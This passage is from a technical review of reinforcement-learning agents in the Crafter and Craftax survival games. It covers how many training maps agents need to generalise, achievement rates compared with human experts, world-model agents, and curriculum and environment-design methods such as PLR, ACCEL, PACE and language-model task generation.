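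The problem disappears if a single policy is best on every map the agent might face. Crafting in Crafter comes close to that because the recipes never change, so an agent might learn it well from a limited set of maps. But the best direction to search for iron or a diamond depends on the map. An agent trained on a few maps can learn routes that work on all of them, so it has little reason to learn what to do when a route fails. When every episode uses a new map, first attempts often fail during training, and agents that then try something else collect more reward. Trying something else after a failure is part of what target pursuit requires, though an agent that merely acts a bit randomly can get some of the same benefit.

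### How many maps do Crafter and Craftax agents play?

At 200 steps per episode, a standard Crafter run includes 5,000 maps, and the 1 billion steps common in Craftax would include about 5 million. Better agents survive longer, so they see fewer maps in the same number of steps. After training for 10 billion steps, the Craftax-Classic agent in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* averaged 944 steps per test episode. At that length, 1 billion steps would include about 1.06 million maps. The true figure for a 1-billion-step run is probably between the two, because episodes get longer as the agent improves.

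Even 1 million maps is about eight times the 128,000 at which the generalisation gap vanished in RandomMazes, and a hundred times the 10,000 that were enough in Procgen. A standard Crafter run has 5,000 maps, which is in the range where the deeper CoinRun network had nearly closed its gap, but far below the 128,000 in RandomMazes.

These comparisons are loose, because the agents in the other games played each map many times. In CoinRun, 256 million steps amount to about 2 million episodes, so an agent with 4,000 training maps played each one roughly 500 times. Crafter agents don't repeat maps this way, so the thresholds would matter only if someone saved the first 5,000 maps and kept training on them.

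Several differences could move Crafter's threshold in that case, and some would lower it. The agent sees so little of a Crafter map at a time that one map holds many different local scenes. Objects also look the same on every map, whereas Procgen varies their textures. And Crafter's creatures move at random, which makes action sequences harder to memorise than in Procgen's games, where the response to each action is fully predictable. Cobbe and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on 500 maps and found that replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones during training improved play on new maps more than any standard remedy for overfitting they tried, such as distorting the images. They expected a smaller benefit in games that are already random.

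Crafter's small window and the need to remember places increase the number of training maps an agent needs, as they did in RandomMazes. The rarity of late achievements also increases it. If an agent gets as far as a diamond on 1% of 5,000 maps, it has experience with diamonds on only 50 maps, and could learn accidental features of those 50 even if its wood collecting generalizes perfectly.

### Pretraining on one Crafter map, and the missing experiment

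Ferrao and Cunha (2025), in *World Model Agents with Change-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, trained agents on a single Crafter map and then moved them to random ones. In the first stage, 1 million steps long, the agents got no reward for achievements. They received a reward for novelty instead,

$$r_i(s) = \frac{1}{n(s) + n(c)},$$

where $n(s)$ counts visits to states like $s$ and $n(c)$ counts how often the latest change in the surroundings has occurred before. Ferrao and Cunha then froze the resulting policy, added a second one, and trained the second for another 1 million steps on random maps with the game's own rewards. The outputs of both policies together determined the actions.

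Ferrao and Cunha compared DreamerV3, which learns a model of the game as its predecessor DreamerV2 did, with IMPALA, an algorithm that doesn't. DreamerV3 collected more reward than IMPALA throughout the second stage. They published learning curves for this stage but no table of scores. Each curve comes from one training run, and its error band shows only the variation among eight test episodes.

Ferrao and Cunha believe that this setup adequately tests whether agents can generalize what they learned to new maps. DreamerV3 did better than IMPALA after this pretraining, but it also did better without any. Ferrao and Cunha didn't test the agents on random maps before the second stage, when a failure to generalize would have been easiest to see. They also didn't pretrain any agents on many maps for comparison, so the effect of using only one is unknown. Fixing only Crafter's initial seed still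 gives a new map every episode, so keeping one map requires fixing the seed of each episode too.

Other studies come close to answering this question. *Better, Faster, Stronger* (2026), which studies agents that build libraries of code for playing Crafter, uses 200 training maps and 30 separate test maps in each of three runs. Because it always uses 200 training maps, it can't show how the gap between training and test performance depends on that number. Yuan and colleagues test on 20 held-out Craftax maps, but they don't vary the number of training maps either. *CrafterDojo* finds little difference between using one "expert seed" and four, but these seeds are separately trained expert agents that another agent imitates, not maps.

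The missing experiment would train the same agent on 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 maps and on an unlimited supply, then test every version on a large set of new maps. Each version would train for the same number of steps, to separate the variety of the maps from the amount of practice. Variety may well be the more important factor. In *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments*, Andres, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) had agents learn partly from recorded play in two Procgen games, and found that the diversity of the recordings mattered more than their quality. The random events on each map would also have to differ between episodes, because otherwise an agent that repeated its actions would meet the same creature moves and could memorise them along with the terrain.

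*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026), which used a small grid game called XLand-MiniGrid, provides a good model for the rest of the design. After removing duplicate layouts, the study used 64 maps for training, 32 for choosing the best saved version of each agent and 64 for testing. It kept another 64 sealed until the final analysis plan was fixed, and it reported the success of random play. Reveron-Fonseca calculated that detecting a difference of 10 percentage points between two kinds of agent took about ten training runs of each. Crafter might need more, since its episodes are longer and results for its rare achievements are noisier. It would also need a separate curve for each achievement, because enough maps for collecting wood could be far too few for finding diamonds.

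## What do trained agents achieve on fresh maps, and where do they stop?

After long training in Craftax-Classic, agents reliably unlock 20 of the 22 achievements on maps they have never seen. The other two are collecting a diamond, which they do in roughly a third of episodes, and eating a ripe plant, which they do less often. The first Crafter agents, in 2021, did far worse. In full Craftax, agents master most of the basic achievements and enter the first dungeon, but almost never reach the floor below it.

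### The first Crafter agents

Hafner trained the first agents on Crafter's images for 1 million steps. The table compares their success rates with those of the human experts.

| Achievement | Random play | PPO | DreamerV2 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | 24.4% | 83.0% | 92.7% | 100% |
| Place table | 4.4% | 66.1% | 85.7% | 100% |
| Make wood pickaxe | 0.3% | 21.1% | 59.6% | 100% |
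| Collect stone | 0.0% | 3.0% | 42.7% | 100% |
| Make stone pickaxe | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 78% |
| Collect iron | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 53% |
| Make iron pickaxe | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26% |
| Collect diamond | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12% |
| Defeat zombie | 0.1% | 2.0% | 53.1% | 84% |
| Place plant | 44.6% | 65.0% | 84.4% | 24% |
| Eat plant | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 8% |
| *Crafter score* | 1.6% | 4.6% | 10.0% | 50.5% |

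DreamerV2 collected stone in 43% of episodes but made a stone pickaxe in only 0.2%, although the pickaxe requires only one wood and one stone. The agent has to bring both to a table and then choose one particular action out of 17. If it has used its wood on the table and the first pickaxe, it has to collect more before returning. Training may also have made the agent less likely to try that action, since Zabounidis and colleagues found that training lowers the probability of actions that can rarely be used. Only a stone pickaxe can mine iron, so none of these agents got far enough to show whether iron was too rare for them to find.

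Longer training got DreamerV2 past this point. After 50 million steps it could make stone tools and, in isolated cases, iron ones. Hafner also saw it dig tunnels, build bridges across lakes, block arrows with stones and wall itself into caves at night. It sometimes planted many saplings, defended them and ate the fruit. Hafner doesn't report how often these behaviours occurred, so we know only that the agent could do these things on some maps.

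### Longer training for PPO

PPO scored low in 2021 partly because of its settings. After Stanić and colleagues adjusted a few of them, PPO's Crafter score at 1 million steps rose to 10.3%, slightly above DreamerV2's. The score reached 15.9% at 2 million steps, 27.1% at 10 million and 29.1% at 20 million. A version with a much larger network reached 30.5%. By 5 million steps, it had unlocked every achievement except collecting a diamond at least occasionally.

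Stanić and colleagues suspect that the diamond's rarity was the obstacle, and point out that agents, unlike people, don't know beforehand that diamonds are worth looking for. But the diamond alone can't account for a score of 30%. An agent that never found a diamond but unlocked the other 21 achievements in every episode would score about 81%, so the agents must also have failed to unlock many of the others reliably.

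Matthews and colleagues trained a PPO agent with memory on Craftax-Classic for 1 billion steps. It reached about 90% of the maximum return. It collected diamonds "somewhat reliably" and ate plants only very rarely, but unlocked every other achievement reliably.

The two remaining achievements, which require the longest search and the longest wait, barely affect the return because each contributes only one point out of 22. An agent that unlocked the other 20 in every episode but never unlocked these two would still get 91% of the maximum. A return of 90% is therefore compatible with almost complete failure on both.

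Ten times more training doesn't make agents collect diamonds reliably either. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, the diamond rate was 35% after 10 billion steps. *SCALAR* (2026), which trains agents on skills that a language model arranges into plans, reports 35–40% for its ordinary baseline agents. Trained agents make the iron pickaxe on nearly every map, so most of their failures come afterwards, when they only have to find and mine a diamond.

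### Full Craftax

The 25 basic achievements of full Craftax, most of them inherited from Crafter, are worth one point each, or 11% of the maximum of 226 points. After 1 million steps, the agents that Matthews and colleagues trained had made progress only on the easiest of these and rarely entered the dungeon. After 1 billion steps, both ordinary PPO and PPO with memory had mastered most of the basic achievements. Memory helped with the intermediate achievements, which are worth three points each. None of these agents made progress on the harder achievements. The PPO agents that Yuan and colleagues trained on random maps for 1 billion steps averaged 27.7 points, or 12% of the maximum.

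Matthews and colleagues also tried three methods that add a reward for novelty. None improved the return, and one, E3B, reduced it considerably. They suggest that the game's own rewards come often enough for an agent to learn from, and that the extra reward distracts it.

Most of the baselines in *SCALAR* enter the dungeon in 80–95% of episodes. The paper attributes this to the top floor of full Craftax being smaller than the Craftax-Classic map, so random exploration often leads to the staircase before the agent dies. But agents must also take a separate "descend" action to use the stairs, and they do so because the designers set larger rewards for deeper floors. Entering the first dungeon, opening a chest, finding the bow, shooting it, defeating both kinds of orc and eating a snail earn 21 points in total, nearly as much as all the basic achievements together.

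These rewards also explain why agents get worse at defeating zombies. During training, the success rate for this simple achievement first rises and then falls, and it ends up lowest for PPO with memory, the agent with the highest return. Zombies live only on the top floor and are worth one point. Suppose the rewards an agent expects underground are worth $V$ (after discounting) if it goes down now, and waiting for a zombie would take $k$ steps. Going down at once is worth $V$, and waiting is worth $\gamma^k(1+V)$, so waiting pays only if

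$$V < \frac{\gamma^k}{1-\gamma^k}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $k = 50$, the right-hand side is about 1.5. Just entering the dungeon brings 3 points, so an agent near the staircase should skip the zombie. The calculation ignores the health the agent might lose in the fight, and that risk makes fighting first even less attractive. The success rate may therefore fall because the agent has learned to spend its time elsewhere, so a fall doesn't show that it has forgotten how to fight zombies. PPO with memory ignores plants entirely in this game, probably for the same reason.

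Matthews and colleagues then trained PPO with memory for 10 billion steps, in four runs. The agents still didn't reach the Gnomish Mines, the floor below the first dungeon, and the return barely improved. The small improvement was a surprise, because the return had still been rising at the end of the 1-billion-step runs. But it also rose at the end of the longer runs, at about the same level. Matthews and colleagues conclude that the late rise comes from the training schedule, which makes the updates smaller and smaller towards the end.

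They don't establish why progress stopped there. One likely reason is that PPO learns only from the agent's own play. Agents that almost never reach the mines get almost no practice in them, and the extra 9 billion steps go mostly into floors they already know. The mines are also harder to survive. A gnome warrior takes 4 health points per hit, compared with 3 for an orc soldier and 2 for a zombie, and the floor is dark unless the player places torches. (A later section describes policies in the form of computer programs that have reached the last floor.)

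### World models and the 1-million-step budget

Other researchers have kept Crafter's original budget of 1 million steps and tried to get agents to learn more from each step. Like DreamerV2, these agents learn a predictive model of the game, or *world model*, and use it for extra practice.

In *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL*, Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) built such an agent for Craftax-Classic. It divides each image into 81 patches and gives each patch a code. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, predicts the codes of the next image from earlier images and actions. PPO then trains the policy on real play and play simulated by the transformer. The agent reached 67.4% of the maximum return. Its score fell to 55.0% when the policy learned only from simulated play, and to 33.5% when simulated play began at the start of training, before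 the transformer was accurate.

Imagined play easily goes wrong when creatures move, because the transformer predicts all patches of an image at once. A cow that could step left or right may appear in both places or in neither. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) reduces such contradictions in Crafter by refining each predicted image in three passes. Kim, Sun and colleagues (2026) introduced another solution, ITC, in *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models*. ITC either copies each patch from the previous image or generates a new one, and it can use each old patch only once. Adding ITC to the agent of Dedieu and colleagues raised the return to 72.5% and the score to 35.6%.

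Copying patches accounts for little of that gain. When Kim and colleagues reran the earlier agent with their own settings, its return was 68.6% and its score was 27.2%. They then adopted a better way of encoding each patch's position in space and time from other work, which raised the return to 71.9% and the score to 33.9%. ITC added the rest. Even the final model predicted the whole next image correctly only 51% of the time.

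In full Craftax, ITC reached 7.09% of the maximum return, ahead of the previous best, the 2025 agent Simulus. EASimulus, a version of Simulus that also learns to predict which parts of its observation will change, reached 7.23% (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026, *From Observations to Events*). The difference between the two scores is smaller than the standard error of ITC's result. The agents also use different inputs, since ITC works from images and EASimulus from a symbolic map.

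| Agent, after 1 million steps | Craftax-Classic return | Craftax-Classic score | Full Craftax return |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 53.2% | 14.5% | |
| PPO with memory (Dedieu and colleagues) | 55.5% | 16.8% | |
| World model of Dedieu and colleagues | 67.4% | 27.9% | 5.44% |
| Simulus | | | 6.59% |
| ITC | 72.5% | 35.6% | 7.09% |
| EASimulus | | | 7.23% |

A score of 7.09% is about 16 of 226 points. That is more than half of what Yuan and colleagues' PPO agents reached with a thousand times as many steps, but less than the 25 points available from basic achievements. World models have made learning much faster, but they have not yet taken agents further into Craftax than PPO did.

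These world-model agents all practice inside their models during training, but none uses its model to plan during play. The trained policy chooses its actions from the current observation and its memory, much as a PPO agent does, so these results don't show that an agent compares possible futures before it acts.

### Are these agents better than people?

Dedieu and colleagues write that their agent was the first to exceed human performance, because its return of 67.4% is above the human experts' 65.0%. On the Crafter score, people are still well ahead, with 50.5% against 27.9% for their agent and 35.6% for ITC. The return is the fairer measure because it leaves out the agents' earliest episodes, but neither measure removes the other problems with comparing human and agent success rates.

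The experts apparently didn't try to unlock every achievement they could. They placed a table and made a wood pickaxe in all 100 games, but made a wood sword in only 45, although it requires just one piece of wood at the same table. They collected a sapling in 67 games and planted one in only 24. Anyone who can make the pickaxe can also make the sword, so these rates mostly reflect what the players felt like doing. An agent, by contrast, receives a point for each of these achievements and trains for a million steps or more to collect those points.

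The players also knew from the instructions that diamonds exist and how to make an iron pickaxe, but the agents had to discover both by trial and error.

The experts and the PPO agent with 10 billion steps of training also played different games. The experts played Crafter, where some maps have no diamond, while the agent played Craftax-Classic, where every map has at least one, according to *SCALAR*. This makes it hard to interpret the difference between the experts' diamond rate of 12% and the agent's 35%. The experts' rate is also imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval would run from about 7% to 20% even if the 100 games were independent, and only five people played them.

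### Why diamonds and plants remain difficult

An agent may fail because the resource is rare, getting it takes too many earlier steps, the reward comes too late, the agent dies first, or it has too little to gain from staying alive. The success rates can rule out some of these explanations in particular cases.

The number of prerequisites was clearly a problem for the agents of 2021, which stopped at the stone pickaxe even though wood and stone were all around them. It isn't the main problem for an agent trained for 1 billion steps in Craftax-Classic, which completes the chain as far as the iron pickaxe on almost every map. Human players lose time all along the chain, and their success rates fall at every stage from the stone pickaxe to the diamond.

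Eating a plant requires few earlier steps, and the grass that yields saplings is everywhere. DreamerV2 planted a sapling in 84% of episodes but ate a ripe plant in only 0.1%, so neither scarce saplings nor a long chain of prerequisites explains the failure. That leaves two explanations, the long wait for the plant to ripen and the danger to the sapling in the meantime. The experts ate a plant in 8 of the 24 games in which they had planted one.

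Some agents also discount the fruit far more heavily than in the earlier estimate of 0.05 points. In their search, Stanić and colleagues settled on $\gamma = 0.95$ instead of 0.99, which reduces the fruit's value at planting time to 0.0000002 points. Kim and colleagues use 0.925, which reduces it further. With these settings, an agent has practically no reason to plant a sapling for its fruit. It plants one for the immediate point and may later come across the ripe plant by luck.

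One result from full Craftax suggests that the incentive matters. After 1 billion steps, the agent trained with E3B ate plants most often, though E3B's novelty reward lowered its overall return. PPO with memory trained for the same number of steps and ignored plants. An agent could therefore learn to eat plants within that budget, under a different reward. It is still unclear whether the ripening delay or the threat to the sapling hinders learning more. Shortening the ripening time without changing the creatures would help answer this.

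With diamonds, rarity and danger are hard to separate. Suppose that an agent with an iron pickaxe finds a diamond with a small probability $\lambda$ at each step, and that its episode ends with a small probability $\mu$ at each step. The probability that it finds a diamond in time is approximately

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\mu}.$$

A success rate of 35% implies that $\lambda$ is about 0.54 times $\mu$. Doubling the number of diamonds would raise the rate to about 52%, and so would halving the risk of death. The success rate alone therefore can't show whether scarce diamonds or early deaths limit agents more. *SCALAR* attributes the failures to both, arguing that the search takes longer than agents typically survive.

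Every Craftax-Classic map is guaranteed to contain a diamond, so an agent's failure to collect one can't be explained by a map without diamonds. In full Craftax, that explanation is a serious possibility. *SCALAR* reports that diamonds on the top floor are a fifth as frequent as in Craftax-Classic, at about 0.1% of stone cells, and that none is guaranteed. If a top floor has 500 suitable cells, the chance that it has no diamond is about 60%. Diamonds are more common on lower floors, which trained agents rarely reach.

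The last explanation, that agents gain too little from staying alive, also follows from the rewards. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a point more than 229 steps ahead is worth less than the 0.1 points an agent loses with one unit of health now. An agent with only the diamond and the plant left to unlock may therefore expect to lose more than it gains by playing on, and in Craftax-Classic, walking into lava ends the episode without a penalty. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* added a penalty of 2 for dying, and both the diamond rate and the plant rate rose significantly. The penalty didn't change how rare diamonds are, how many tools they require or how slowly plants ripen, so none of these can explain the improvement. But it also gives an agent more reason to avoid zombies and arrows, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from avoiding such dangers and how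 much from agents no longer being able to end the episode without a penalty.

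## Does choosing the training maps improve results on new ones?

The generator produces random maps without regard to what an agent still has to learn, so agents get little practice at tasks they rarely complete, such as mining a diamond. In *unsupervised environment design*, an algorithm selects, edits or creates maps during training, favouring those that expose the agent's weaknesses. In Craftax, most methods that only select or edit maps have done no better on new maps than random sampling, and several have done worse. One from 2026 did improve the return, by about 13%. Methods that also change the task, the rules or the starting position have gained 11–17%.

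Selecting maps may not help much by itself, because an agent that trains on fresh random maps already maximises $J(\pi)$, its average return over the generator's distribution $q$. A test on normal maps measures the same quantity. An agent that trains on selected maps maximises its average return over a different distribution, and the best policy for that distribution may not be the best for $q$.

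Selection can still make learning faster. Suppose an agent has just learned to make an iron pickaxe, and only one map in 50 has a diamond close enough for it to reach. Replaying those maps gives it far more practice at mining diamonds, and the practice carries over to new maps because diamonds look and behave the same on every map.

### Regret, and how to estimate it

Most of these methods rank maps by *regret*, the best achievable return on a map minus the agent's own. With $G(\pi, m)$ again standing for the expected return of policy $\pi$ on map $m$,

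$$\text{Reg}(\pi, m) = \max_{\pi'} G(\pi', m) - G(\pi, m).$$

Low returns alone would be a poor guide to which maps to train on, because the best achievable return varies between maps. An agent that averages 20 points on a map where the best policy averages 22 can gain only 2 more there, but it can gain 35 on a map where it averages 25 and the best policy averages 60.

As Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) note in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, computing regret requires an optimal policy for every map, which is generally unavailable. An early method, PAIRED, trains a second agent and uses its return in place of the optimal return. This takes a lot of compute, so later methods use only a single agent and its critic.

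They start from the critic's error at each step,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $V(s)$ is the future reward that the critic predicts in state $s$. The error is positive when a step turns out better than predicted. Adding up the errors from step $t$ onwards, with later ones counting for less, gives

$$A_t = \sum_{k \ge t} (\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\,\delta_k,$$

where $\lambda$ is a setting between 0 and 1. Yuan and colleagues describe three scores in common use:

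| Score | Formula | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | Average of $\lvert A_t \rvert$ over the episode | Results better or worse than predicted |
| Positive value loss | Average of $\max(A_t, 0)$ | Only results better than predicted |
| MaxMC | $R_{\max}(m) - V(s_0)$ | A best past return on the map that exceeds the prediction at the start |

Suppose the critic predicts that the agent will collect 5 more points. If the agent collects 8, the first two scores rise. If it collects 1 and then walks into lava, the absolute error rises but the positive value loss doesn't.

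Luck also affects all three scores. Suppose an agent's returns on one map have a standard deviation of 5 points because the creatures and some of its own actions are random. If the returns are roughly normally distributed, the best of ten episodes will be about 7.7 points above the average, so MaxMC will be high even if no policy could improve that average. MaxMC is probably also higher on maps where valuable resources are easy to reach. The first view is mostly grass, so the critic can't predict that a diamond lies just outside it.

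Even exact regret would have a drawback in a game where the agent sees so little of the map at once. The best policy for a given map can go straight to the diamond, but a player new to the map wouldn't know where it is. Some regret therefore remains however good the agent becomes, and the map keeps its priority even after the agent has learned all it can from it. Monette and colleagues call this "regret stagnation".

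### Replaying and editing maps

The simplest method, and the usual baseline, is random sampling: the agent trains on whatever the generator produces.

*Prioritized level replay* (PLR) keeps a buffer of maps with high scores. In the version that Matthews and colleagues tested in Craftax, the buffer holds 4,000 maps, and the program chooses at random between two options, each with probability one half:

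1. The agent plays new random maps and learns from them. The program scores each map and stores those with high scores, discarding lower-scoring ones when the buffer is full.
2. The agent trains on maps from the buffer. The program draws them partly by score and partly by how long ago it last used them, so that no map goes unused for too long.

When maps are drawn by score, each map's chance is proportional to one divided by its rank, so the top ten of the 4,000 maps get about a third of these draws.

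Robust PLR differs only in that the agent learns solely from maps in the buffer, which is meant to keep poor maps from influencing the policy. The agent still plays new random maps so that the program can score them, but it learns nothing from that play, which is about a fifth of the total with the settings used in Craftax.

ACCEL adds editing. It makes small random changes to maps in the buffer, scores the results and keeps the ones with high scores, so changes can accumulate over many rounds. Matthews and colleagues tried three kinds of edit, all on the top floor of Craftax:

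- *Noise* alters the numbers from which the generator builds the terrain.
- *Swap* exchanges two cells, at least one of them in the central 16 × 16 area, near where the player starts.
- *Restricted swap* allows only plausible exchanges, such as stone for ore or grass for a tree.

### The 2024 Craftax experiment

Matthews and colleagues tested the agents on 20 normal maps after 1 billion steps of training. Plain PLR did best and ACCEL with unrestricted swaps did worst. Random sampling, robust PLR, and ACCEL with noise or restricted swaps performed about equally.

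Robust PLR had beaten plain PLR in earlier work on mazes. Matthews and colleagues suggest it lost this advantage in Craftax because the game's generator reliably produces good, solvable maps, so learning from random ones does no harm. They also gave every method the same number of game steps, so robust PLR made fewer updates.

The agents trained with unrestricted swaps found diamonds in more than 30% of episodes on their own selected maps but in only 7% on normal ones. Restricted swaps had a similar but smaller effect. Agents trained with them reached the Gnomish Mines in 1% of episodes on selected maps and almost never on normal ones.

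Matthews and colleagues think the selected maps may simply have been easier. A swap can move ore or a diamond from a distant mountain to the area around the player, and the maps the selection methods favoured tended to have more resources near the start.

Any agent would find fewer diamonds where they are harder to reach, so the drop from 30% to 7% doesn't by itself show poor generalization. But these agents also came last on the test maps, so training on edited maps helped less than training on random ones. They may have learned to search near the start, which works on edited maps but wastes time on normal ones.

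### Why random sampling is hard to beat

Matthews and colleagues attribute random sampling's good results partly to testing on in-distribution maps. Earlier studies tested agents on maps unlike those the generator produced, and environment design generally did better on them.

Yuan and colleagues, who developed the PACE method, later tested the same types of method in both situations. In MiniGrid, a set of simple grid games, their agents trained on mazes with randomly placed walls and were then tested on 12 mazes designed by people. In Craftax, the test maps came from the normal generator.

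| Method | MiniGrid: designed mazes solved | Craftax: reward on normal maps |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 59.9% | 27.7 |
| PLR | 70.1% | 25.4 |
| Robust PLR | 65.0% | 23.8 |
| ACCEL | 65.0% | 22.7 |
| PACE | 82.8% | 31.2 |

Random sampling came last on the designed mazes and second on the Craftax maps, as the explanation predicts. But another difference between the games could produce the same pattern. Monette and colleagues show that MiniGrid's random generator produces some trivial mazes and some impossible ones, so selection can remove more unsuitable maps there than in Craftax.

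In the two Craftax studies, PLR beat random sampling in 2024 (Matthews and colleagues) but finished 2.3 points below it in 2026 (Yuan and colleagues). Matthews and colleagues scored maps with MaxMC, while Yuan and colleagues used the absolute error for PLR and a different discount factor. PLR's advantage in Craftax evidently depends on details like these, though neither study isolates the cause.

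### Scoring maps by how much the agent changes

PACE replaces regret with the size of the change that a map causes in the policy. Let $\theta$ stand for the policy's parameters and $J(\theta, m)$ for its expected return on map $m$. The program lets the agent play the map, makes a trial update from $\theta_{\text{old}}$ to $\theta_{\text{new}}$, and measures the difference. For a small update, the improvement on that map is approximately

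$$\Delta J \approx \nabla J(\theta_{\text{old}}, m)^\top (\theta_{\text{new}} - \theta_{\text{old}}).$$

If the update is one step of size $\alpha$ in the direction of the gradient, then $\nabla J = (\theta_{\text{new}} - \theta_{\text{old}})/\alpha$, and substituting this gives the score:

$$\Delta J \approx \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\lVert \theta_{\text{new}} - \theta_{\text{old}} \rVert^2.$$

Yuan and colleagues present this as a motivation, not as an exact description of training with PPO. One complication is noise. An agent can only estimate the gradient from its own play, and for an unbiased estimate $\hat g$,

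$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \hat g \rVert^2 = \lVert \nabla J \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert \hat g - \nabla J \rVert^2.$$

The second term is pure chance, so a map with erratic results can get a high score even if the agent learns little from it. The formula also concerns improvement on that map itself, which may not help the agent on other maps.

In the test on 20 normal Craftax maps, PACE beat random sampling by 3.5 points on average, or about 13%. It had the highest reward of all five methods on 17 maps and beat random sampling on 18. Its gain over random sampling had a standard deviation of 2.8 points across maps, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2.1 to 4.8 points for the average gain.

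PACE's advantage over random sampling is mostly on difficult maps, as one would want from a method that directs practice to an agent's weaknesses. It led by an average of 6.9 points on the five maps where random sampling did worst, but by only 0.6 on the five where random sampling did best.

The true gain is probably somewhat smaller, because Yuan and colleagues searched for good settings on the test maps. This could help PACE but not random sampling, which has no buffer size or replay probability to adjust. The paper also gives two values for PACE's interquartile mean (an average of the middle half of the results), 0.694 in the text and 0.750 in a table, so the rewards on individual maps are a safer basis for comparison.

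### Maps of intermediate difficulty

Monette and colleagues treat environment design as an optimisation problem. The agent adjusts its policy, and the program adjusts the probability $y_m$ of training on each map $m$, to maximise

$$\sum_m y_m\, s(\pi, m) + \alpha H(y).$$

Here $s$ is a score such as regret, and $H(y)$ is the entropy of the probabilities, which is largest when all maps are equally likely. The second term keeps the program from putting all the weight on one map. Monette and colleagues prove that, under assumptions including a fixed set of maps and regret as the score, the procedure converges to a policy that small changes can't improve.

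Monette and colleagues' Craftax experiment uses a different score, based on *learnability*, which the proof doesn't cover. If an agent solves a map with probability $p$, the map's learnability is $p(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 0.5$ and zero for maps that the agent always or never solves. Craftax has no single definition of solving a map, so they instead use the standard deviation of the agent's returns on a map and reduce the score of maps where its average return is unusually high or low.

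With this score, their method outperformed PLR on new maps from the normal generator. They show the gain only as learning curves, so its size is hard to state. A simpler method with the same score did about as well, which suggests that the score matters more here than the optimisation procedure.

They also found that their method worked better in Craftax when they never replaced the maps in the buffer, which meant the agents trained on 4,000 fixed maps. At 1 billion steps, the budget in the 2024 experiment, that would be an average of 250,000 steps per map. The agents' good results on new maps suggest that 4,000 maps are enough to prevent severe memorisation in Craftax. However, Monette and colleagues don't compare scores on training maps with scores on new ones, so a smaller gap could remain.

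### Dreaming in Code: changing the task as well

Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, gave a language model control over the rules and the goal as well as the map. The model writes short programs, each of which specifies a starting situation, adjustments to the rules and a goal made up of Craftax achievements. Training proceeds in a loop:

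1. The program picks an earlier task that the agent completes at least half the time.
2. The language model receives a description of the task and the agent's success rates, both on that task and in the normal game.
3. It describes a new task and then writes the code for it. About 60% of these programs run without errors.
4. The agent trains on new tasks, older ones and the normal game, which always gets at least 20% of the practice.

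One task gave the agent a stone pickaxe, three iron and three coal, with a table and furnace already in place. It only had to make iron armour and go down to the dungeon. Once the agent did well, the language model wrote a harder version. The agent now started with a wood pickaxe, some wood and some stone, and had to find the ore and build the table and furnace itself.

The agent receives a bonus for completing a goal, equal to at least twice its recent average return in the normal game. Without this bonus, it collected the easy rewards nearby and ignored the goal.

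Mitsides and colleagues trained eight agents for 2 billion steps and tested them on 1,024 unseen maps from the normal game. Their average return was 48.55 points, 17% higher than the 41.59 from the best alternative, ordinary training with a fresh random map for every episode. Ordinary training in turn beat both PLR and a method that selects maps by learnability. All the agents in the comparison used PPO with a transformer as memory.

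The gain includes abilities that the other agents largely lacked. The agents entered the Gnomish Mines in 32% of episodes, compared with 9% for the best alternative. They defeated a gnome warrior in 15% of episodes, which the others almost never did. They also made iron armour in 47% of episodes, compared with 15%, so they were better equipped when they reached the mines.

Mitsides and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered.

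| Version | Return on normal maps |
|---|---|
| Full method | 48.55 |
| Earlier task picked at random | 46.44 |
| Smaller language model (30 billion parameters instead of 235 billion) | 44.38 |
| Language model sets only the goal | 42.82 |
| Language model gets no information about the agent or earlier tasks | 41.12 |
| Ordinary training | 41.59 |

Setting goals without changing the world improved on ordinary training by only about 1 point, and changing the world without using information about the agent's performance gave no improvement. The benefit depends on tasks that match the agent's current ability, and on help with the earlier steps so that it can practise the later ones.

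The comparison holds the number of game steps equal, but not the computing time. On the same hardware, the full method took about 32 hours and ordinary training about 9.

### Anchor-and-Harvest: the same idea without a language model

*Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaced the language model with fixed rules based on Craftax's recipes and on which achievements must come before others. Their program records agents' progress during training, such as the floor they have reached and the tools they carry. It then starts an agent with that progress on a newly generated map and gives it one achievement to complete. For some tasks it also makes the game easier at first, such as by weakening enemies, and restores the normal rules as the agent improves. Part of the training always takes place in the normal game from the normal start.

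After about 2 billion steps, Zhu and colleagues tested each agent ten times on each of 1,024 normal maps. Three agents trained this way averaged 46.70 points, compared with 41.91 for three agents with the same network and ordinary training. This is a gain of 4.8 points, or 11%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 6.9. A second set of three agents averaged 46.08. Halfway through training, the first set was only 2 points ahead, and the confidence interval included zero.

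The recorded progress that gives the method its name and the gradual changes in difficulty mattered less than expected. Agents still averaged 46.42 without the recorded progress and 46.10 with each task's difficulty fixed. With both changes, the average was 45.14, but results varied so much between the three training runs that even the advantage over ordinary training became uncertain. These agents still had other help, including extra equipment in certain tasks, so the results don't show that a normal start would have been enough.

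None of the agents completed any of the nine achievements worth 8 points, which belong to the deepest floors. On shallower floors, agents with similar returns sometimes had very different abilities. In the second set, the three agents averaged between 45.3 and 47.5 points, but one defeated a gnome warrior in 25% of episodes, another in 2% and the third in none.

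## What happens when more than the map changes?

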